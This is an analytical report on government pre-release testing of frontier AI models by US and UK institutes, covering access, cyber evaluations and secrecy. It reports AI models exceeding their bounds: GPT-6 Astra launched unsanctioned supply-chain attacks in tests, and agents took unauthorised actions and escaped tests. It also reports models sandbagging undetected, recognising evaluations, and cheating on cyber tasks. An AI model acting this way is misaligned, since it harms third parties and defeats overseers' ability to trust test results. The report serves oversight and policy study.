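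The US centre plays only a supporting role in this work. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead it and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She would give the assessments to federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

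The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this does not remove powers officials have under other laws.

### Pressure without a licence

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those powers. *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. They were Fable 5, a consumer model, and Mythos 5, a stronger cybersecurity model. The government had discovered vulnerabilities in Anthropic's guardrails, according to *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Anthropic complied but suggested that the problem was narrow.

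Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations. To end the remaining restrictions, Anthropic tightened its guardrails and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. So the US government got at least part of its access through negotiation while it was blocking the company's best products.

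The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The company launched the model with the government approving each customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not exist at that point. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026) concluded that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

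According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for the partners they give early access. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources described the government as dictating the choice of partners. Both could be right, since a developer may have no legal duty to cooperate and still see no sensible alternative.

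### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had told officials to design the framework with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August.

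The government's tests measure AI models' hacking ability, and developers are invited but not required to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The review covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep tight control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Excluding open models is strange if the purpose is to catch dangers before release, because nobody can recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

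The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman chose to reveal that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, and called the process "productive". If another company says nothing, it could have refused a review, done badly in one or preferred not to discuss it.

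Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued for the policy under freedom-of-information law and received 132 pages. The pages revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a set of hacking tests could help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes the fair point that this hardly justifies hiding the definition of a covered model. Without that definition, outsiders cannot tell which developers the government should have heard from.

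### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the American request

Britain seemed to have kept its access during the summer. On 16 June, four days after the export controls, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though the model was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations.

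On 1 September, Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and this time UK AISI did not receive Mythos. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos lets approved users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. British testers could presumably use Fable as ordinary customers, but only with those blocks in place.

The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. According to ITPro, it was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about the report in the House of Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks"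 as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

Parliament also had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee wrote to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and to demand a reply by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The letter was about an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos.

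De Zoete acknowledged the missing model in a letter published that month. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he noted that Anthropic had announced at launch that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and said that UK AISI spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies. He did not give a reason for the decision in that passage or accuse Anthropic of breaking an agreement. Such a mild response suggests that UK AISI may not have had a contractual right to the model.

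A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who explained the request with "Because they're American companies" and claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Business Standard).

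The official's account is compatible with the British test of Astra, which OpenAI had also submitted to the American government. If the American review came first and was quick, UK AISI could still have tested the model before its release. A rule about who goes first can therefore preserve British testing or eliminate it, depending on how long the American review takes and whether the developer waits for the British one before release.

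It remains unclear who decided that UK AISI should not get Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request, and Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. Neither statement establishes that the request came before the decision. Anthropic also had its own reason to be cautious. Ticong recounts that, weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. These incidents are another possible explanation for the decision, though no source shows that they influenced it.

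The dispute was awkward for Prime Minister Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for this privately, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

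This was 17 days after Politico's report and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The interruption may have lasted more or less than 17 days, because nobody has disclosed when the White House made its request. Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, which comes from Google, not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He spoke of working to "retain" access, and ministers have never confirmed that UK AISI had lost it more widely, as The Indian Express noted. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, by contrast, reported that testing had "resumed". Whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 is not public.

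In practice, UK AISI gets access only if the developer offers the model and the developer's home government allows it. The British government describes its arrangements as voluntary agreements with developers and does not mention the home government's permission. The US government may not have needed a formal order, because a company that lost its two best models to export controls in June has good reason to take a request seriously in September.

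### Why developers agree

One reason developers grant access is that government testers can help them. UK AISI's findings led Anthropic to change its defences, and the US centre can test models in classified settings that a company can't reproduce. Nuclear plants invite peer reviewers for much the same reason. A developer's willingness to grant access for this reason depends heavily on trust, because it has to show the testers its weaknesses before they can help.

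A developer also looks more responsible if it can point to a government test. Altman told Axios in September that engaging closely with the institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable. But developers can also get this kind of credit from sources other than UK AISI. The day after the Mythos 5.1 story broke, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had investigated incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

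Voluntary testing may also help developers avoid regulation, because a law is harder to justify if it compels companies to do what they already do. The evidence that this motivates them is circumstantial. The US centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Negotiations must have begun before those reports, but the companies had reason to prefer an agreement they helped to write.

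In the United States, developers' strongest motive for granting access is probably to keep the government's goodwill. The government buys AI, controls exports and influences which customers get a new model first. Before the events of June, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic because the company would not let its technology be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute had nothing to do with testing, but it showed developers how much a bad relationship with the administration could harm them.

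Britain has far less bargaining power with developers than the United States. When UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic faced bad publicity and a question in Parliament, but the Cabinet Office continued to praise its cooperation. A developer forced to displease one of the two governments would readily choose the British one.

Cooperation also has risks for developers. Testing takes time, models and secrets can leak, and a government that learns of a weakness can act on it. The order of 12 June followed the discovery of flaws in Anthropic's guardrails. Other developers could reasonably conclude, regardless of who found the flaws, that officials might use a test result to stop a product. That would give them a reason to fix what they can before testing and to share less voluntarily.

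### Who can start or stop a review

| | Who can start it? | Who can prevent or stop it? | What does refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSART mission | The operator, through its government | The operator or its government | No formal penalty |
| Voluntary-offer safeguards | The IAEA, at any facility on the state's list | The state, by removing the facility | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Full safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | The IAEA | The state can shut inspectors out, but breaches its agreement | A Board finding and possible referral to the Security Council |
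| US centre | The developer, under an unpublished agreement | The developer, as far as outsiders can tell | No published penalty, but a risk of official displeasure |
| UK AISI | The developer | The developer or, in practice, the US government | Bad publicity |

Formally, AI testing most resembles an OSART mission. The need for a second permission, from the government, makes the two more alike, because a nuclear plant's request also has to go through its government. But the IAEA belongs to all its member states, and neither Switzerland nor the owners of Mühleberg had to worry about giving a foreign government an early advantage. UK AISI belongs to one state and wants to examine another state's most valuable technology, so the US government has a reason to hesitate even if it thinks British testers are excellent.

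US pressure discourages refusal, as full nuclear safeguards do, but the consequences of refusing are less predictable. A state that blocks an inspection knows which body will judge it and what that body can do, whereas a developer that turns down the US government might lose a contract, face export controls or suffer no consequences. The pressure may be enough to secure access, but outsiders can't count on that access or check that the government treats every developer alike.

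Voluntary-offer safeguards would be a modest step up from the present arrangements. In the nearest AI equivalent, OpenAI would list its models in development and UK AISI would pick which to test, so OpenAI would have to keep all of them ready for examination. Neither institute is publicly known to have the right to pick models this way.

Leaving is also slower in the nuclear system. North Korea had to give three months' notice of its withdrawal from the NPT, so the IAEA's Board and the Security Council had time to respond before it took effect. By contrast, Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for about a week before the British public learned from a newspaper that UK AISI had not tested it.

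## What the testers receive and how they test

A developer that agrees to a test still has to decide what access to give. It could give UK AISI a login for the product its customers will use, or let the institute's researchers study the model's internal workings. Both count as pre-deployment access, but testers can draw very different conclusions from each.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describes three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Black-box testers can send requests and read the answers, but see almost nothing else. Grey-box testers get some of the internals and fuller documentation. White-box testers get everything, including the weights and the training data. The project, which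 Google supported, covered private testing companies and independent researchers and left out government regulators, but the government institutes face much the same technical choices. There is no agreed minimum level of access for a serious test.

### From the finished product to the weights

Testers with access to the finished product can find out what a criminal with a subscription could get from it. They can also search for jailbreaks, and according to DSIT, every system that UK AISI had tested by December 2025 remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. But testers with only the product often can't tell why a request failed. The model might lack the information, it might have the information but be trained to refuse, or a separate program called a classifier might have blocked the exchange.

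Testers can more easily measure what a model is able to do when its guardrails are reduced or removed. That ability is what would matter if an attacker found a jailbreak or stole the weights. The US centre often receives such versions, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber guardrails. The drawback is that the public cannot buy these versions, and UK AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its findings do not reflect how the models perform in public use, with the guardrails on.

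Recent models usually write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. The raw reasoning can help testers see whether a model failed because it was stuck or because it decided to stop, and whether it suspected it was being tested. UK AISI read Astra's raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, could also see Astra's reasoning. It had no access to the raw reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

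Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. UK AISI's tests suggested that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Testers can learn from internal documents how the developer trained the model, which dangers it considered and what its own tests found. They can then focus on the weak points and check the developer's reasoning as well as its product. Stephen Casper and others argue that testers without this context may mistake the cause of what they observe, and Hurel and colleagues take up the argument. UK AISI has had at least some of this material. Its September 2025 post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public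 tools and details of their guardrails. Such documents are still the developer's own account, much like the information package that a nuclear plant sends to an OSART team before the visit.

Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on chosen examples. Testers can use it to see how easily someone could train the guardrails away. It can also help expose a model that has been performing below its ability, if a little training produces a suspiciously large improvement.

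With the weights, testers could run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, examine its internal activity as it answers, and alter parts of it to see what changed. They would also know exactly which model they were testing. Neither institute is publicly known to have fine-tuned an unreleased commercial model or held its weights. UK AISI researches methods that use a model's internals, and it can try them on models whose weights are public.

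### Time, secrecy and security

Testers also have limited time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could run high-volume tests with the model's reasoning visible on only two of those days. The institutes rarely disclose how much time they get, but UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model and published the institute's findings on 3 September.

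Much of the work has to happen before the model arrives. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network. That is far longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 offers the US government. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on that network took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers with three days would therefore have to run many copies at once, and the developer would have to supply the computing power.

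Some questions are too sensitive to send to a company's ordinary servers, because a question about a weapon can reveal what the state already knows. NIST's agreements with developers therefore support testing in classified settings by staff with security clearance. NIST has not explained how developers deliver models for these tests. If a developer installs a copy inside a government facility, the government physically holds the weights, though the agreement might still forbid government testers from examining them.

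Deeper access creates more security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its guardrails, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after it should have ended. They argue that developers restrict access because they fear such losses, which leaves testers without the information they need. They propose matching the protections to the risk, for example by giving testers only what a particular test requires and ending their access on a fixed date.

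The RUSI list mostly concerns people who might steal or misuse a model. In the summer of 2026, testers learned that they also had to contain the model itself. UK AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its evaluations, and said on 1 October that work remained. OpenAI, whose own agents had escaped a test in July, promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran its next big hacking test with the internet off. Developers now have good reason to ask how secure a testing institute is before they send it a model without guardrails.

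### One evaluation from start to finish

The institutes' tests have had to become much harder. UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November that year and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks at the time. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

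UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks are puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each one tests a skill in isolation, but someone attacking a company has to combine dozens of steps over hours or weeks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute's modelling of AI risks led it to build its own networks. Public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented defenders' monitoring. UK AISI chose to study the threat of a model that attacks a company's network from beginning to end with nobody guiding it.

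Experts built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", with deliberate weaknesses arranged in a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. Testers count the steps each model completes, so they learn something even when it fails, because a model that stops at step 22 has shown more ability than one that stops at step 5.

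UK AISI needed a human baseline to interpret the result, so it estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. To measure this properly, the institute would have to time several professionals on the same network, which is expensive. The estimate is good enough to show that the task takes serious work, but not that a model is faster or more reliable than a professional.

The testers then had to get the model's best performance, which is known as elicitation. They explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. A token is a small chunk of text, often part of a word, and the number a model may use limits how long it can work. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so UK AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. UK AISI later reported that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can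 solve, and even how fast AI as a whole appears to be progressing, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

Models can act differently each time, so the testers repeated the whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

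The rise from 3 to 6 successes could be due to chance, because each version had only ten attempts. The standard 95 per cent intervals for the true success rate overlap a great deal, running from about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 successes and from about 31 to 83 per cent for 6. If the versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. A second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

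UK AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

UK AISI built its next network, Zero Energy, to find out. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The network had automated defences and no deliberately planted route to success. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In the results it published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2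 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A network fault let the models start further inside than UK AISI had intended. The result is still a large advance over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model could break in from outside. The next version will test inside and outside starting positions separately. Nobody was defending this network or the earlier one in real time. The NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

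### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

The hacking simulations measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. In an evaluation published on 28 September, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets without being told to.

The testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated all the computers and websites, so Astra could not harm anyone. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through outside software it relies on.

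According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). Even the lower rate could produce many attacks if customers gave the model millions of similar tasks.

UK AISI published its own, higher figures 25 days after OpenAI's. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 12 per cent that OpenAI published and UK AISI's 29.2 per cent probably come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack, so neither should be taken as the definitive rate at which Astra misbehaves.

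In a subset of runs that were especially likely to produce an attack, the raw reasoning showed that Astra always considered what was in scope and often went ahead anyway. The counts alone could not have ruled out that it had simply overlooked the limits of the exercise. Astra also asked for permission, which the older models never did. The reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

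Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This result and UK AISI's can both be right, because most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI built its exercise around recent cases in which models had done so. UK AISI also found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but acknowledged that its evaluations covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

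### Limits on what a test can establish

A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. UK AISI described its December results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. A capable model can fail by chance, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Running more attempts reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if testers gave the model poor tools, too small a budget or an obstacle unrelated to the skill they wanted to measure. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the industrial simulation, so testers learned little from its failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

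A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes a reassuring score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. In 2025 UK AISI tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

The released version may differ from the one the institute tested, because developers often keep training a model and adjusting its guardrails until shortly before release. OpenAI said of the December results that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter protections, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those changes made the product safer than the test suggested, but further training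 can also make a model more capable than the one the testers saw. Developers can also update a product after release. Astra's median time on Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 with a new version released less than three months after the original.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5's reasoning showed it in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low counts of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's character either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had so little time.

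Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that UK AISI's exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI responds that, in real incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is little reassurance.

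More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. Testers can also set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did so for its coding simulation and still found about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This method catches only the suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra is better than its predecessors at working without written reasoning.

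Cheating creates a different problem for capability scores. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it didn't use, so testers have to read the record of a run as well as the score.

Finally, the developer supplies the system the test runs on. As long as the weights stay on the developer's computers, the institute has to trust that it is testing the right model, that the guardrails are off and that the model is running at full strength. A classifier left on by mistake could make a capable model look incompetent. There is no public evidence that a developer has deceived either institute in this way. Honest mistakes are a more immediate concern, and both sides have made them. UK AISI misconfigured its Zero Energy network, and OpenAI had to correct Astra's published scores on a set of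 health questions after misconfiguring the evaluation.

### Seals, samples and instruments

Nuclear safeguards inspectors also work on someone else's premises and start from the host's records, but they bring their own seals and instruments and can obtain samples. Such samples revealed the gaps in North Korea's declaration.

UK AISI has good testing tools of its own. It designs the tasks, builds the simulated networks and scores the attempts, and its testing software, Inspect, has been public since 2024. A developer that hasn't seen the tasks can't choose easy ones. But the institute normally has no equivalent of the sample a nuclear inspector takes, because the model stays in the developer's possession. The institute sends tasks to the model and studies the responses, as if an inspector had to ask plant staff to run each sample through the plant's own machine.

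Pre-release testing also has no equivalent of the seals used in nuclear safeguards. A developer could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, during the test and again at release. An institute would need to watch the calculations or do them itself, since outsiders would otherwise be relying on the developer's word. The fingerprint would also have to cover the classifiers and other software around the model. Even an honest developer would change the fingerprint whenever it improved the model, so somebody would have to decide which changes required a new test.

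A better sample of a model would be much harder to arrange. Nuclear inspectors can learn about a batch of plutonium from an amount far too small to make a bomb. But testers can't learn how a whole model behaves from a small part of its weights, and a full copy is the complete product, which anyone with enough computing power could run.

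## Who sees the results and what they change

When government testers find a way past a model's guardrails, they usually tell the developer first, because only the developer can fix the model. The testers' own government may hear next, and the public may read about the flaw months later or never. Neither government has published the full terms on which its institute tests models, so outsiders have to infer much of who is told, and when, from individual cases.

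UK AISI says its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. It does not mention the public in that description, although it publishes some of its results.

The American rules for sharing results are more restrictive. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to White House officials. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that companies will learn how their own models scored, but warns that employees without a security clearance may not. Those employees could include the engineers who would have to fix any problems found. Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified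 summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

She expected freedom-of-information requests to fail too. That was slightly too pessimistic, because Protect Democracy obtained some pages. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

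### Government tests in system cards

The public often learns about a government test from the model's system card, which the developer writes. GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because OpenAI and UK AISI both published figures on its tendency to attack outside targets.

OpenAI published its figures with the model, and UK AISI published its own, higher figures 25 days later. OpenAI did not hide the problem, and the two may have counted different things. But during those 25 days, customers deciding whether to use Astra had only OpenAI's lower figures for how often it did this.

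The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers are better at finding flaws, which may be true, since they have far more money and staff. But the US centre had found serious flaws in an OpenAI product a year earlier, and it could have reported others privately or in a classified setting. Readers can't tell from a system card, because they don't know which findings the developer left out.

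Cards also go out of date. Later that summer, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in the institute's cyber tests. A customer who had read only the card released with the model would not have known this.

OpenAI is responsible for the wording of its card and UK AISI for that of its posts, but the few public terms don't show whether either can review the other's text before publication. Such a review would be acceptable. A nuclear plant can comment on a draft OSART report, and readers know this because the IAEA publishes the procedure. In AI, a reader who finds a mildly worded passage can't tell whether the testers thought the flaw was minor or the developer asked for a gentler description.

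### What UK AISI publishes itself

UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and the Astra models name the model and give its scores. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests and more than 30 models but names few of them. As techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains, it presents aggregated results.

Some findings lose little when they are aggregated. UK AISI tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Success rates on those tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, though UK AISI added that models were still unlikely to manage it in real conditions. A minister can use that trend to decide how much to worry without knowing which model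 produced each result.

The missing names matter more for guardrails. UK AISI found that some systems were far harder to jailbreak than others, and attributed this mostly to how much effort and money the company had put into defences. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would want to know which had invested more. But UK AISI has sensible reasons not to say, because naming the weakest system would help criminals choose a target, and the company concerned could refuse the next test.

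In November 2026, UK AISI's advice to the prime minister became public within a day. The institute's directors dated their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the 29th, and Burnham asked them to publish it the following afternoon. They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months".

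These judgements are unusually frank for an official document about an industry the government is trying to attract. But they are about AI development in general, so they don't help anyone compare developers.

The letter probably told Burnham little he did not already know. He had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and 10 Downing Street referred to his conversations with UK AISI "over recent days". Publication mainly showed everyone else the advice behind his campaign for a G20 agreement on AI. At the same time, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A prime minister who found the advice inconvenient could presumably have kept it private.

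### How American publication stopped

The US centre used to publish assessments of individual models. After its joint evaluations with UK AISI in 2024, it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. The Miami Herald reported that the centre also announced a total of more than 40 evaluations that May. This total counts completed tests, whether or not anyone outside saw the results.

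In early June, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The White House also had the centre remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The original account is a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, also available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

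The Journal's sources described a struggle over control of testing. Some officials believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power, which suggests that at least one developer preferred civilian testers to the security agencies. In the statement the Journal printed, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross, said the whole administration was working closely together, and did not dispute the instruction.

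On 26 June Senator Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Both evaluations he cited were of Chinese models, so it is less clear how much he wanted the centre to reveal about American ones.

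Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News, though Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had raised the matter earlier. By August the original explanation was also becoming less convincing. The administration finished its testing framework at the beginning of that month, but the centre had still not resumed its reports when the Associated Press wrote about it on 8 November. The centre still publishes on methods, including a draft that month on measuring uplift, so outsiders can read how it thinks people should test models, but not how the models performed.

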